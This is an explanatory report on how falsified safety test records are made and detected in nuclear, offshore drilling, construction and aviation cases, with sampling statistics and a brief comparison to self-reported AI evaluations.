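# Detecting falsified safety test data, and who is liable for it: high-hazard industries and AI evaluations

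## Who produces safety test records and how they are falsified

A safety test record is written evidence that equipment will work when something goes wrong, for example that a reactor's control cable will still carry a signal during an accident, that a cladding panel will not feed a fire, or that an oil well's valves will close. In nuclear power, construction and offshore drilling, the company that has to pass the test often runs it, or chooses and pays the laboratory that does. Regulators and buyers then judge the equipment largely from the company's paperwork.

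Falsifying a safety test record means knowingly making it differ from what somebody did or measured, and includes selecting results without disclosing it. Investigators have found falsified records for South Korean reactors, for products used on the outside of Grenfell Tower in London, which burned in 2017, and on drilling rigs in the Gulf of Mexico. The people involved have much the same roles everywhere. An operator runs the hazardous plant or product line and is responsible for its safety. Contractors build, maintain or test for the operator. Overseers check both, and may be public regulators or certifiers, which are private bodies that inspect or test for a fee and issue certificates that others rely on. Catching a false record nearly always requires comparing it with something the falsifier did not control, such as a second record, an object or a repeated measurement.

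### One cable, from requirement to acceptance

In 2004 Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), the state-owned operator of South Korea's reactors, decided for the first time to buy safety-grade control cable from a domestic maker. Such cable must meet the nuclear safety law, the regulator's guidelines, and two industry standards, IEEE 323 and IEEE 383, according to *Method and Experience of Equipment Qualification(EQ) for Cable in NPP* (2014), by Jeong, Bhang and Park of KHNP's own research institute. The cable should last more than 40 years and still work in an accident. To age specimens artificially, the laboratory heats and irradiates them. It then puts them in a chamber that simulates a loss-of-coolant accident while they carry their rated load and voltage. The insulation resistance of a control cable has to stay above one megaohm. Afterwards the laboratory bends the specimen, immerses it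 in water and applies a high voltage for five minutes. Jeong and colleagues add that aged specimens seem more likely to fail the accident simulation than fresh ones.

This account of the cable comes mainly from Philip Andrews-Speed of the National University of Singapore, quoted at length in Nuclear Monitor's *Nuclear corruption and the partial reform of South Korea's nuclear mafia* (2020), a campaigning article. The winning bidder, JS Cable, could not yet make cable to the specification. It chose a Korean firm, Saehan TEP, to do the testing, but Saehan lacked the capacity for the accident simulation and passed the job on to RCM Technologies in Canada. RCM tested six samples and one passed. JS Cable sent six more and two passed. These results match the regulator's count of nine failures out of twelve, reported in Bellona's *South Korea nuke plant operator honcho steps down over forged reactor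 cabling* (2013). But nobody had irradiated the two later samples that passed before they were tested, so at most one sample in twelve had passed the test that the standards describe.

At this point there was a true source record (the first trace a test leaves), which consisted of the Canadian laboratory's readings and graphs. But the project needed a summary report full of passes. According to Andrews-Speed, KHNP told its reviewer, the plant design company KEPCO E&C, to make the results acceptable, and KEPCO E&C, Saehan and JS Cable agreed to modify the Canadian reports until every sample met the standard. Lee Un-chul, chair of the regulator, the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission, said it had found fabrication in graphs as well as in results.

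KHNP bought from JS Cable, JS Cable engaged Saehan, and Saehan engaged RCM, so neither laboratory's client wanted to hear about a failure. The reviewer, the design company KEPCO E&C, was hardly more independent. Prosecutors indicted some of its officials for allegedly taking bribes from the testing company, according to The New York Times' *Scandal in South Korea Over Nuclear Revelations* (2013). The testing company's top officials and investors included current and former KEPCO E&C employees or their relatives, according to a longer extract of the article that The Himalayan Voice (2013) reposted. These were accusations at the time, and they leave it unclear whether the pressure on the reviewer came mainly from its customer or from the laboratory.

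The regulator was the last to be involved and had the least information. Andrews-Speed writes that until a 2014 amendment, the nuclear safety act did not address safety standards for parts, and KHNP oversaw its own supply chain. The commission learned of the cable from an anonymous tip, when the cable was already in four reactors.

A regulator would need a very large staff to collect all such data itself. After the South Korean forgery scandal, officials reviewed about 240,000 test documents and found 277 forgeries among 22,000 documents for 20 reactors and 2,010 among 218,000 for a further eight units, or about one in a hundred overall (World Nuclear News, *Indictments for South Korea forgery scandal*). The tests also need equipment that even a commercial testing firm may lack, and offshore tests are repeated often on rigs far from any government office. So the regulator sets the requirement,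 the company pays for the test, and the regulator reads the summary. Some agencies choose this arrangement openly. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, cites the Energy Star efficiency label, for which the Environmental Protection Agency leaves evaluation to independent certifiers.

The arrangement works as long as someone can trace the summary back to the source record. In South Korea that was often impossible. Andrews-Speed writes that the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety counted 2,114 falsified test reports and another 3,408 that were unclear or that it could not verify.

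### Five forms of falsification

| Form | What the falsifier does | What an auditor would compare |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Reports a test that nobody did | The report with the traces a real test leaves: instrument files, staff rosters, the state of the equipment |
| Alteration | Changes a value, graph or date from a real test | The report with a copy of the source record that the reporting company never held |
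| Selective reporting | Gets several results and presents the favourable one as the only or the typical one | The number of results in the report with the number the laboratory produced |
| Substitution | Tests a specimen that differs from the product on sale | The specimen's composition, batch and delivery papers with those of the product |
| Concealment of failures | Keeps a failed test from people entitled to know of it | The tests reported with the tests that the laboratory booked, ran or invoiced |

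The simplest way to falsify a test record is to fabricate it. One company servicing an offshore platform sent the regulator documents for mandatory safety tests that it had never performed, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior Office of Inspector General's *Offshore Servicing Company Failed to Conduct Mandated Safety Tests* (2023). Investigators also found that several safety valves on the platform had been in bypass for at least 59 days, and possibly 223, which nobody could have learned from the documents alone.

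The Korean cable reports are a case of alteration, as is a changed entry in an airline's maintenance record. An auditor can easily compare an altered report with the source record, provided the copy comes from the laboratory and not from the company. The comparison fails when the source record is itself falsified. Offshore crews regularly pressure-test the blowout preventer, the device that shuts in a well in an emergency, and a recorder draws the result on a circular paper chart. The Inspector General's *Investigation of Falsified Safety Test on an Offshore Drilling Rig* (2015) describes a contractor's employee who worked the recorder by hand, a practice known as spinning the chart. The same office's *Corporation Falsified Results of Required Test* (2020) describes a drilling crew that manipulated the pressure test itself so that a faulty system appeared to pass. A report copied accurately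 from such a chart will match it, so the auditor needs a second instrument or a repeat of the test. New tests exposed the faulty control cable in two further Korean reactors, which failed both the flame test and the accident simulation, according to World Nuclear News' *Recabling delays Shin Kori start ups*.

In selective reporting, every number in the report can be true. If JS Cable had submitted only the three of its twelve samples that passed, no figure in the file would have been wrong. The seismic data for Japan's Hamaoka nuclear plant are an example of selective reporting. The auditor doesn't know how many times the laboratory ran the test and can find out only from someone who does.

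Substitution played a large part at Grenfell Tower. Arconic, which made the cladding panels, held a 1997 British fire test result for Reynobond 160 PE, but the panel on the tower was Reynobond 55 PE. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) describes the differences in core and coating, and notes that the laboratory had expressly limited its results to the specimens it tested. In July 2006, Arconic's UK sales representative warned senior colleagues by email that the company had given customers certificates that did not apply to the products they were buying. An auditor could have found the mismatch just by comparing the product names on the test report and the invoice.

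Celotex made most of the insulation boards on Grenfell Tower. The Independent reports that the inquiry found Celotex had tested a system in 2014 with fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards in critical positions, and that the test report omitted them. The delivery note for those boards, which would have contradicted the report, is missing. Inside Housing's *Systematic dishonesty by product manufacturers very significant reason for Grenfell's deadly cladding* reports that the inquiry raised the possibility that the test house's burn hall manager had removed or destroyed the note. He denied knowing about Celotex's plan, but the inquiry rejected his denial.

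A manufacturer can conceal poor test results by leaving them out, without falsifying any number or specimen. According to Global Insulation's *Final report on Grenfell Tower fire released*, the inquiry accused Arconic of hiding "very poor" fire results from certification bodies. A certifier who sees only what the manufacturer sends cannot notice such an omission, and would have to ask the laboratories what else they had tested.

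A single case can involve more than one form of falsification. In the Inspector General's *Investigation of Falsified Blowout Preventer Test Chart*, a platform manager hid a failed pressure test from federal officials and then had workers make up a chart to fill the gap in the records, which is concealment followed by fabrication. The use of two unirradiated cable samples was a substitution within a case of alteration.

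### Error and permitted judgement

A person falsifies a test record when he writes down a result he knows is wrong, whatever his reasons; a technician who misreads a gauge has only made a mistake. The Inspector General found that the man who spun the chart did it to compensate for test equipment that worked badly, but the man still pleaded guilty to knowingly tampering with the recorder. Comparing two records can show that they differ but seldom shows what anyone knew, which is why an email like the one at Arconic is such important evidence.

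Permitted judgement is harder to distinguish from falsification, because it may look exactly like selecting results. The European fire test that Arconic used in 2004 calls for at least three specimens and takes the mean. If the mean fails, the laboratory may burn two more, drop the highest and lowest of the five, and use the mean of the remaining three. On an invented scale where a mean above 100 fails, specimens at 90, 95 and 130 average 105, so the product fails. If two more specimens come in at 85 and 100, the laboratory drops 85 and 130, and the remaining three average 95, so the product passes. Discarding the worst result is proper here because the rule existed beforehand and anyone with all five figures can check that the laboratory followed it.

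Engineers have even more room in the heat-ageing of cable. They commonly convert years of service into days in an oven with the Arrhenius equation, which describes how reactions speed up with temperature:

*t*(service) / *t*(oven) = exp[(*E*/*k*)(1/*T*(service) − 1/*T*(oven))]

*T* is absolute temperature, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *E* is the activation energy, a property of the insulation that someone has to measure or assume. If *E* is 1.0 electronvolt, about 24 days at 120 °C simulate 40 years at 50 °C. If *E* is 1.2 electronvolts, about 7 days are enough. An engineer can defend either value of *E* if he has evidence for it and records that evidence. If he chooses the higher value because the cable would not survive 24 days, and invents the evidence, he has falsified the qualification. An auditor would have to compare the assumed value with the material data behind it to distinguish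 a defensible choice from a falsified one.

### Audit, inspection, certification, investigation

The kind of check determines which of these comparisons anyone makes. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, defines inspection as examining the thing itself to decide whether it conforms to requirements. An audit is a process of gathering information and judging objectively how far requirements set beforehand are met. Verification, a separate term, means confirming that a claim about past results is truthful. An auditor can therefore correctly audit a laboratory's procedures without comparing any report with its source record, if the requirements don't include that comparison.

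Certification is a third party's statement that a product, process, system or person meets a requirement, and it often relies on tests that others performed. ISO/IEC defines a third party as independent of the provider and having no interest in the product as a user. An outside consultant who acts for a manufacturer and under its control still counts as the first party, so even a laboratory with its own premises may not be independent.

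Investigators start from a suspicion and try to establish who did what and who knew. In the spun chart case, the suspicion arose during a routine inspection, when federal inspectors found blowout preventer documents that looked wrong. They issued two citations to the rig operator, and their bureau then asked the Inspector General's energy investigators to review the matter further.

A self-reported AI evaluation is a test of an AI model that its developer runs, scores and publishes. It goes through the same steps. A law or the developer's own safety policy requires the test, and the developer's staff run it with their own software and settings. The source record is a set of logs on the developer's computers, and the developer summarizes the results in a document called a system card. The nearest equivalent in the older industries is the supplier's declaration of conformity. Carnahan and Phelps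 describe such declarations as generally suited to products whose failure would do little harm, or for which there are adequate penalties or ways to remove them from the market. Often no outside reviewer reads the logs before the developer publishes, so nobody outside the company has anything to compare the system card with.

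## Checking records against source evidence and statistical patterns

An auditor who doubts a test result can check it without repeating the test, either by tracing the figure back through the records that a real test leaves behind or by examining hundreds of figures together to see whether they look like real measurements. Tracing can take days for a single result, but it can prove that a record is false. Statistical screening is quick and cheap, but it only gives the auditor a reason to look more closely.

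### From the reported figure back to the instrument

Suppose an entry in a chemical plant's maintenance file says that on 3 March a technician fitted a new seal to a pump and pressure-tested it at 14:10. The auditor should pick this entry herself, because a plant manager would pick one with good paperwork. She then copies the original file directly from the pressure gauge, since anyone at the plant could have edited a copy on a shared drive. A digital gauge typically stores the whole pressure curve with a time and a serial number, whereas the maintenance file may have only one figure and the word "pass".

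Next she checks the entry's edit history in the maintenance software to see who typed it, when, and what it replaced. An entry for 3 March that was typed on 20 May may still be true, because technicians often write up their work late. But it is weak evidence of what happened in March, so she needs something that dates from that time.

Parts are often the best evidence, because recorded replacements can be checked against stock and purchases. If the plant recorded fitting forty new seals in a year, but started the year with five in stock and bought thirty, at least five of the replacements never happened or used parts from an unknown source. The supplier has its own copies of the invoices, which nobody at the plant can alter. The work order should name the same pump and part number. Attendance records show whether the technician was on site at 14:10, and the calibration log shows whether the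 gauge was in the plant that day or away for calibration.

An inspector who starts from the report can catch a test that nobody did, but not a failed test that somebody left out. To find omitted failures, she also has to start from the gauge's memory or the laboratory's list of bookings and ask the plant for its report on each run.

Certified Environmental Services, a New York firm, sampled the air at asbestos removal sites. According to the EPA (2015), the US environmental regulator, the firm admitted that in some cases its employees had sampled air without entering the work area, overstated sampling times, and failed to calibrate their pumps. An auditor could have checked the calibration records and compared the sampling times with the sign-in sheet for the sealed area. A missing signature would have been weaker evidence than a signature at the wrong hour, since people forget to sign. The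 firm pleaded guilty to negligence after an appeals court reversed its convictions from an earlier trial.

Tracing fails if someone tampers with the sample before the first record exists. Energy Resource Technology (ERT), an oil company in the Gulf of Mexico, had to send a laboratory monthly samples of the water its platforms discharged. The oil and grease in that water could not exceed a monthly average of 29 milligrams per litre. In 2014 the company began to suspect that contract operators were pouring the samples through coffee filters first, according to The Maritime Executive's *$4 Million Fine for Gulf of Mexico Operator*. The laboratory could have measured a filtered sample accurately and reported the result honestly, and an auditor would have found that every record matched. ERT itself investigated the tampering and reported it to the government.

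### An overdue engine modification at Air India Express

In 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency ordered airlines to replace certain seals and rotating parts in CFM International's LEAP-1A engines, because manufacturing defects could cause the parts to fail and throw out debris at high energy. Air India Express had an Airbus A320 with LEAP-1A engines, registered as VT-ATD.

India's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation, carried out a routine audit of Air India Express in October 2024, according to Business Today's *DGCA slams Air India Express for delay in engine fix* (2025). The auditors found that the airline had missed the deadline for modifying an aircraft engine, but records in its maintenance software, AMOS, showed the work as done on time. In a confidential memo of March 2025, officials wrote that the AMOS records had "apparently been altered/forged"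 to make the work appear on time, and that the accountable manager had failed to ensure quality control.

Reuters made the memo public in July 2025 in a story that Arab News ran as *Regulators warned Air India Express about delay on Airbus engine fix* (2025). The airline told Reuters that its technical team had missed the deadline because of a records migration on its monitoring software, and that it fixed the problem soon after finding it. The airline gave no dates and did not directly answer the allegation about altered records. After the memo, it removed the quality manager from the post and suspended the deputy continuing airworthiness manager. A source with direct knowledge told Reuters that the aircraft had made only a few trips after the deadline.

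A software migration explains how staff could lose sight of a deadline, but it less easily explains why the records showed the work as done. A careless migration could have that effect if, for example, the new system filled every empty completion date with the due date. The edit history would help to distinguish such an error from falsification. A migration changes thousands of entries within a short time under a system account, whereas someone hiding one overdue job changes one or two entries under a personal login. The engine shop's work order and the serial numbers of the parts in the engine would then establish when the work was done. Reuters reported no such evidence on either side, and the officials wrote "apparently", so the falsification remains an allegation, although the airline acknowledged missing the deadline.

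Airlines also leave traces that they cannot edit. In November 2025 the parent company, Air India, told the regulator that it had flown a different A320 on eight commercial flights with an expired airworthiness certificate. The regulator fined it ten million rupees. The Indian Express' *Air India fined Rs 1 crore by DGCA* found eight flights in public flight-tracking data for 24 and 25 November. Although the airline reported itself in this case, an auditor could use the same data to count how often an aircraft flew after a missed maintenance date, whatever the airline's own records contained.

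### Blowout preventer charts made by hand

ERT, the company with the filtered water samples, also ran the platform where a manager, Race Addington, hid a failed blowout preventer test. The crew carried out the test on 27 November 2012. The chart covered only six of the seven required components, and nobody had signed or dated it, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Louisiana's *Man Sentenced for False Statements in Relation to Blowout Preventer Testing*. Addington saw it the next morning and had workers invent a new one, which he gave to federal inspectors when they arrived for a routine inspection on 29 November.

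The Project On Government Oversight's *When All Hell Breaks Loose* says that the forged chart showed a failed test. An inspector explained this to Addington and issued a citation, apparently believing the chart was genuine. Later that day, the regulator received a telephone tip about unsafe welding and a falsified pressure test, and an investigation began.

Until then, no one had compared the invented chart with evidence its makers did not control. The real chart still existed and looked very different. Investigators also showed an inspector a video of two men making the false chart. His comments are in the Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Inspector General Report on BOP Test Falsification and Exhibits obtained by POGO*. The chart recorder's housing was open, which it never should be during a test. One man tapped the side of the housing, as if to imitate the vibrations that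 a real test leaves on the paper, and one rolled the chart by hand to draw the lines he wanted. The recorder was not connected to the blowout preventer, which stood 40 to 50 feet away on the other side of the facility.

The video also contradicted both men's explanations. Addington told investigators that the chart came from a test of the recorder and that the inspectors had taken the wrong paper from the files. Kenneth Johns, a contractor's supervisor who had signed the chart, claimed he had signed it in advance and been testing a pump, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Louisiana's *Texas Man Pleads Guilty to Making False Statements*. The inspector replied that the men in the video were not testing a pump and nobody would test a recorder with its housing open. Both men pleaded guilty to making false statements and received probation. The Inspector General reported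 a $4 million fine for ERT, which also covered the unsafe welding and the water samples.

The inspector read the false chart carefully and understood it, but did not recognise from the chart alone that it was false. He had learned to make such charts himself when he worked in the industry. If the two workers had drawn a passing test, he might have had no reason to issue even the citation. Addington later told Project On Government Oversight that people would be shocked at how often crews falsify these tests. He gave no figures, and he had an interest in making his own offence look ordinary.

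Paperwork alone can be enough to expose a forgery when the forger is clumsier or the inspector luckier, as in the case of the spun chart. The Inspector General found no pattern of similar conduct by the contractor's other employees, and the man responsible received three years' probation and a $3,000 fine.

### What invented numbers look like

Statistical analysis can't detect a single made-up number if it is plausible, but someone who has to make up hundreds usually copies, guesses or rounds, and each of these habits leaves a pattern.

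Copying is the easiest kind of falsification to recognise, because two real series of measurements rarely contain the same values in the same order for long. Guessed values tend to vary too little, since people avoid the occasional extremes that real instruments give. If calibration has shown that a gauge's repeated readings of the same object scatter by about two units, a series that never strays by more than half a unit is suspect. There may be a harmless reason, such as software that averages several readings before storing a value.

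Results can also bunch just under a legal limit, as researchers found in pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. If platforms with a limit of 29 milligrams per litre report many values of 27 and 28 but almost none of 30 or 31, someone may be lowering the high readings. But a plant that controls its process well will also stay just under the limit, and a factory that removes rejects before the final measurement should show a sharp drop in results at the limit.

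The final digits of measurements are useful because nobody cares about them, including the forger. If a gauge reads to a fine enough scale, each digit from 0 to 9 should end about a tenth of the readings. Suppose an auditor has 100 readings, of which 28 end in 5 and 8 end in each of the other nine digits. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count, which here is 10:

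χ² = (28 − 10)²/10 + 9 × (8 − 10)²/10 = 32.4 + 3.6 = 36.0

The ten counts must add up to 100, so only nine of them can vary freely, and the statistic has nine degrees of freedom. If the digits were uniform and independent, the statistic would exceed 27.9 once in a thousand such sets and reach 36.0 or more about four times in a hundred thousand. So p, the probability of a deviation at least this large by chance, is well below 0.001.

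This rules out chance, but leaves fraud and several innocent explanations. Rounding is unlikely, because a technician who reads a dial to the nearest five units will produce too many zeros as well as too many fives, and only 8 readings in this example end in 0. A default value is more likely. Some laboratories enter a fixed number when there is too little of a substance for the instrument to detect. If that number is 0.05 and it occurs 20 times, each final digit appears 8 times in the other 80 readings, and nothing is wrong. The auditor can test this by checking whether most of the readings that end in 5 are the same number.

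The test is also worthless if the product hardly varies. If a factory makes parts whose diameters differ by only two or three thousandths of a millimetre, and records them to the nearest thousandth, the final digits will cluster around the final digit of the target size.

When an auditor screens many files, most of those with a low p-value may be honest, because p is not the probability that the data are honest. About 1% of the South Korean nuclear test documents were forged. Suppose the same share of 10,000 files is forged, and a screen flags half of the forged files and 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 50 forged files and 99 honest ones. The auditor would have only 149 files to trace instead of 10,000, but she would be wrong to accuse anyone on the basis of the screen alone.

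### Copied pellet measurements at Sellafield

State-owned British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL) made mixed oxide (MOX) fuel at a pilot plant on its Sellafield site in England. The fuel consists of small pellets of plutonium and uranium oxide, which must fit inside metal rods. A laser gauge measured the diameter of every pellet and rejected those outside the tolerance. Workers then took a small sample from each lot and measured it again by hand.

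*The Misuse of Spreadsheets in the Nuclear Fuel Industry* reports that some workers took a spreadsheet of micrometer readings from an earlier lot and changed the lot and batch numbers. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) classes the case as one of cloned spreadsheets. The European Parliament (2000) noted that workers admitted to investigators that they had copied previous data.

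BNFL informed the regulator, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, on 10 September 1999, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (2000), the record of the British Parliament. The Independent contacted the company the same day with leaked information about the falsification, according to *Critique of NII Report on British Nuclear Fuels MOX Fuel Quality Control* (2000) by Green Action, a Japanese group that campaigned against the fuel. The dates do not show whether BNFL would have come forward if the newspaper had not contacted it.

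A ship was then carrying MOX fuel to Japan for Kansai Electric's Takahama reactors. Nuclear Engineering International initially reported that none of the fuel on board was affected. Edie reported that by mid-December BNFL and the inspectorate had identified three delivered lots with too many similarities in their data sheets, which each contained about 600 measurements. A BNFL spokesman denied that these were further cases of falsification. According to Green Action, the company admitted the falsification two days before a Japanese court was due to rule on whether Kansai could load the fuel.

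Honest sheets share some runs of readings by chance, so an auditor needs a threshold for how long a shared run must be to suggest falsification. Suppose a reading can take ten equally likely values. Two honest readings then agree one time in ten, and five in a row agree one time in 100,000. But two sheets of 600 readings have about 355,000 pairs of places where such a run could start, so honest sheets would share three or four runs of five on average. A shared run of ten would occur in about one pair of sheets in 29,000. The inspectorate told campaigners that it had analysed all 392 lots bound for Takahama. Comparing one sheet per lot with every other gives 76,636 pairs, among which honest workers would produce two or three shared runs of ten on average. A shared run of fifteen would be convincing, because chance would produce one in fewer than one such investigation in 30,000. Real diameters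 cluster around a target and agree more often than this, so the auditor would have to set the threshold higher.

A quicker method is to compare each reading only with the reading in the same row of another sheet. This gives fewer chance matches, but it misses a block that someone has moved. The inspectorate's statisticians missed such a block in lot P814, where someone had copied a large section of one spreadsheet to a different place in another. The inspectors conceded that their method could not have caught this, but maintained that it did not invalidate the rest of the analysis. Green Action replied that a screen which missed such a crude trick could not support conclusions about the extent of the falsification, and that the job had needed forensic statisticians. Both have a point, because missing one lot does not clear the lots that the screen flagged, but it does mean that the number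 flagged is a minimum.

Kansai Electric had a better comparison, because the laser gauge had already measured every pellet. If the workers had drawn pellets at random, the hand measurements should have had roughly the same distribution as the laser measurements of the whole lot. Kansai picked out 16 lots where the two differed especially widely. In some, the distributions had quite different shapes; in others, the hand measurements were more widely spread than those of the whole lot, or had peaks that the whole lot lacked. A worker who copies measurements from another lot risks this kind of mismatch unless he also has the laser data for both lots.

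A mismatch between the laser and hand measurements can have an innocent explanation. The laser took its three readings within a band of about 2 millimetres near the middle of a 13-millimetre pellet, so an honest hand measurement nearer the end could differ. Green Action, citing Kansai's account, also reports that when a sampled pellet measured out of tolerance, workers turned it 90 degrees to find an acceptable reading. That would be selective reporting if they did it secretly. But the inspectorate's officials wrote that BNFL and its customers had agreed on conditions for repeating measurements, so whether the turning was falsification depends on whether those conditions allowed it.

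The inspectorate published its report on 18 February 2000 and blamed a systematic management failure, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The inspectors could not establish a motive, but they pointed to tedious work, poor plant design and a data logging system that workers could easily manipulate. According to the World Socialist Web Site (2000), a partisan outlet, the inspectors found that the falsification affected 31 lots of about 4,000 pellets, involved workers from four of the five shifts and went back to 1996. BNFL dismissed five process workers, its chief executive resigned, and Japan banned further imports of its MOX fuel.

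The inspectors nevertheless considered the fuel safe because the laser had checked every pellet, and the energy minister repeated this in Parliament. Green Action disputed it because the laser had not measured the pellets' ends. If the inspectors were right, the workers had falsified a largely redundant check, which may partly explain why they found it so easy to skip.

One German case shows that copied data do not always hide a bad result. BNFL said that in 1996 someone accidentally deleted a set of acceptable measurements and replaced it with data from the previous lot, an explanation the minister relayed in Hansard. An auditor looking for duplicates would find this copy as easily as one that concealed a failure, and could not tell from the numbers which kind it was. The German operator still had to shut down its Unterweser reactor, where the fuel had performed without trouble for almost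 three years.

The inspectorate had screened only the Japanese fuel. Its officials later wrote that they first learned of problems with BNFL's Swiss fuel from The Independent on 23 December 1999.

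## Sampling, retesting and unannounced visits

The British inspectors checked every record for the fuel bound for Japan, but few overseers have the staff to do that, so most check a sample. If an inspector draws her sample at random, she can calculate the detection probability, which is the chance of finding at least one false record if some exist. The calculation fails when the company can predict or influence what she will look at, as a contractor apparently could before the November 2025 fire at Wang Fuk Court, a Hong Kong housing estate.

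### How many records to check

Suppose a company holds *N* records, of which *d* are false, and an inspector picks *n* at random. She can choose *n* records from *N* in C(*N*, *n*) ways, where C(*N*, *n*) = *N*!/(*n*!(*N* − *n*)!). To miss every false record, she would have to choose all *n* from the *N* − *d* true ones, which she can do in C(*N* − *d*, *n*) ways. Every choice is equally likely, so the probability that her sample includes at least one false record is

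*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *d*, *n*)/C(*N*, *n*)

If 10 of 500 records are false and an inspector checks a random sample of 50, the sample leaves out 450 records, so the probability that it misses a particular false record is 450/500. If it misses that one, the probability that it misses the next is 449/499, and so on down to 441/491 for the tenth. Multiplying these ten fractions gives a probability of about 0.345 that the sample misses all ten, so it includes at least one false record about 65% of the time.

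An inspector usually wants to go the other way, from a tolerated probability of missing everything, β, to a sample size. The ten fractions are all close to 1 − *n*/*N*, so β is roughly (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*, which gives

*n* ≈ *N*(1 − β^(1/*d*))

For a 95% chance of including a false record, β is 0.05 and the formula gives 129.4, which rounds up to 130 records. The exact formula gives 129. That is about a quarter of the file, but the proportion falls quickly in larger files. If 100 of 5,000 records are false, the same 2%, checking about 150 is enough. If only one of 500 records is false, the inspector would have to check 475 for the same chance of including it.

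A clean sample is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. If our inspector checks 50 of 500 records and finds nothing wrong, she can rule out 28 or more false records at the 95% confidence level, but there could still be as many as 27.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the approximate formula when it checks that a country has not diverted nuclear material to weapons. It sets *d* to the number of items someone would have to tamper with to obtain a significant quantity, roughly enough for a bomb. If that quantity is 8 kilograms and a store has 500 containers of 1 kilogram each, a thief has to empty at least eight, and inspectors have to check 157 for a 95% chance of picking at least one of the emptied ones. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* shows that the exact calculation changes the sample size by at most three items in all cases relevant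 to safeguards.

Differences in how much the items hold matter more, because the agency's formula assumes that they all hold the same amount. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* models a thief who empties as few items as possible when the amounts vary. If four of the 500 containers held 2 kilograms each, he could get the 8 kilograms he needs from those four alone, and a random sample of 157 would include at least one of them 78% of the time instead of 95%. Safety records have a similar weakness, because one false record for a vital valve may be as dangerous as ten for minor parts. An inspector can check all the records for vital parts and sample the rest.

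In February 2014 South Korea's nuclear regulator announced that it had sampled 2,075 foreign-made reactor components since mid-2013 and found forged documents for eight, or about 0.4%. That is less than half the rate of forgery in the test documents that officials reviewed after the cable scandal. If the sample was random, the same check on all the components it was drawn from would probably have found forged documents for between 0.2% and 0.8% of them. An inspector who checked only 50 of the 2,075 would have had about an 18% chance of including at least one with a forged document.

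### Forgeries that pass inspection

The eight Korean cases include only the forgeries that somebody recognised. An inspector can check a false record without recognising it, so the formula has to allow for this. If she recognises each false record she checks with probability *r*, her chance of missing everything is roughly (1 − *rn*/*N*)^*d*. Suppose ten of 500 records are false and she checks 50. If she has an even chance of recognising each false record, the detection probability falls from 65% to about 40%. To reach 95%, she would have to check about 260 records instead of 130.

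Even this is optimistic if one person forged all ten records in the same way. The inspector will then probably recognise all of them or none. If she has an even chance of recognising them, her chance of finding at least one is half of 65%, or about 33%. If the forgeries are perfect, *r* is zero, and she could read the whole file without finding one, so she would have to compare it with something outside the file.

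At Wang Fuk Court, the contractor renovating the outside of eight residential towers had wrapped them in scaffolding and protective netting that was supposed to be flame-retardant. The Housing Bureau's Independent Checking Unit supervised the work. The inquiry found that the unit accepted forged netting certificates sent through a messaging app, without verifying the batch or sending netting to a laboratory, according to Lai's *Wang Fuk Court fire report uncovers six major deficiencies in departments*. Ku Siu-ping, a senior surveyor in the unit, told the inquiry that the bureau relied on certificates to judge the netting. He admitted that he later learned the certificate was fake, according to TVB News' *Wang Fuk Court hearing revealed Housing Bureau failed to follow up* (2026).

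Officials at another department, the Labour Department, could have found a problem without any skill in spotting forgeries. Typhoons damaged the netting in 2025, and the contractor replaced some of it with netting bought that summer. When the department asked for documents on the new netting, the contractor sent certificates from January 2024, which can't have covered it. Officers did not notice because they made no cross-check, according to RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster. China Daily (2026) reports that an official named Lam said the department had checked the results but not the date, and that its staff lacked the expertise to tell whether the document was authentic.

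### Predictable samples at Wang Fuk Court

The fire spread through seven of the towers and killed 168 people. Victor Dawes, the inquiry's lead lawyer, said netting that was not fire-retardant was very likely a key reason it spread so quickly (Leung, 2026, *Substandard work and evasion of oversight helped fuel deadly Hong Kong fire*).

The first official tests after the fire suggested that the netting was fine. Those samples came from the ground floor of a block the fire had not reached, according to The Real Deal's *Hong Kong construction under scrutiny after deadly fire* (2025). Police then collected samples from 20 locations across the estate. The seven that failed came from upper, middle and lower floors of four blocks, according to The Standard's *Netting samples at Wang Fuk Court fail fire retardant tests*. If the same share of the netting had been bad during an earlier inspection, an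 inspector who sampled five random places would have had an 88% chance of collecting some of the bad netting.

In December 2025, Hong Kong's anti-corruption agency said that, to fool inspectors, netting that met the standards had been installed at the base of the scaffolding, where they usually take samples, according to Oman Observer's *Hong Kong contractors used unsafe netting* (2025). A falsifier who knows that an inspector will sample only from certain places can make sure those places contain no bad items. The probability of detection is then zero, however large the sample.

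According to *房屋局大火前一年曾巡宏福苑監督驗棚網*, a report of the first evidence hearing by the Hong Kong news site HK01, Ku admitted that the unit had done all its netting tests on low floors or on the roof. Dawes said that the unit had evidently chosen places where testing was easy, and worried that the contractor could have exploited this. But some of the failed police samples came from lower floors, so the contractor had not put compliant netting on all of them. The inquiry published its report on 29 October 2026, and the press accounts that describe its findings on inspections mention a different deception, which depended on advance notice. The main evidence that the contractor placed compliant netting at the base is therefore still the agency's statement.

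Inspectors can make it much riskier for a company to put false records where they rarely look by adding a few random checks. Suppose an inspector usually checks 50 of the file's 500 records, all from the 100 that are easy to reach, and the company has put all ten false records among the other 400. She will find none of them. If she picks ten of her 50 checks at random from the other 400, she has about a 23% chance of including at least one false record, and the company can no longer be sure that any record will go unchecked.

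### Advance notice

The inquiry's report describes an attempt to substitute materials before an announced visit. HK01's *宏福苑報告｜對宏業、鴻毅作最嚴厲譴責* reports that when the contractor, Prestige Construction & Engineering, learned that the unit planned to test netting, it hurriedly ordered 115 compliant nets to try to pass. That was less than 3% of the 4,500 nets its scaffolding subcontractor had ordered that were not flame-retardant. The new nets would not have made the estate safer, but they might have been enough for the places an inspector was likely to check. Lai reports the inquiry's conclusion that advance notice gave contractors time to replace bad materials and made the inspections ineffective.

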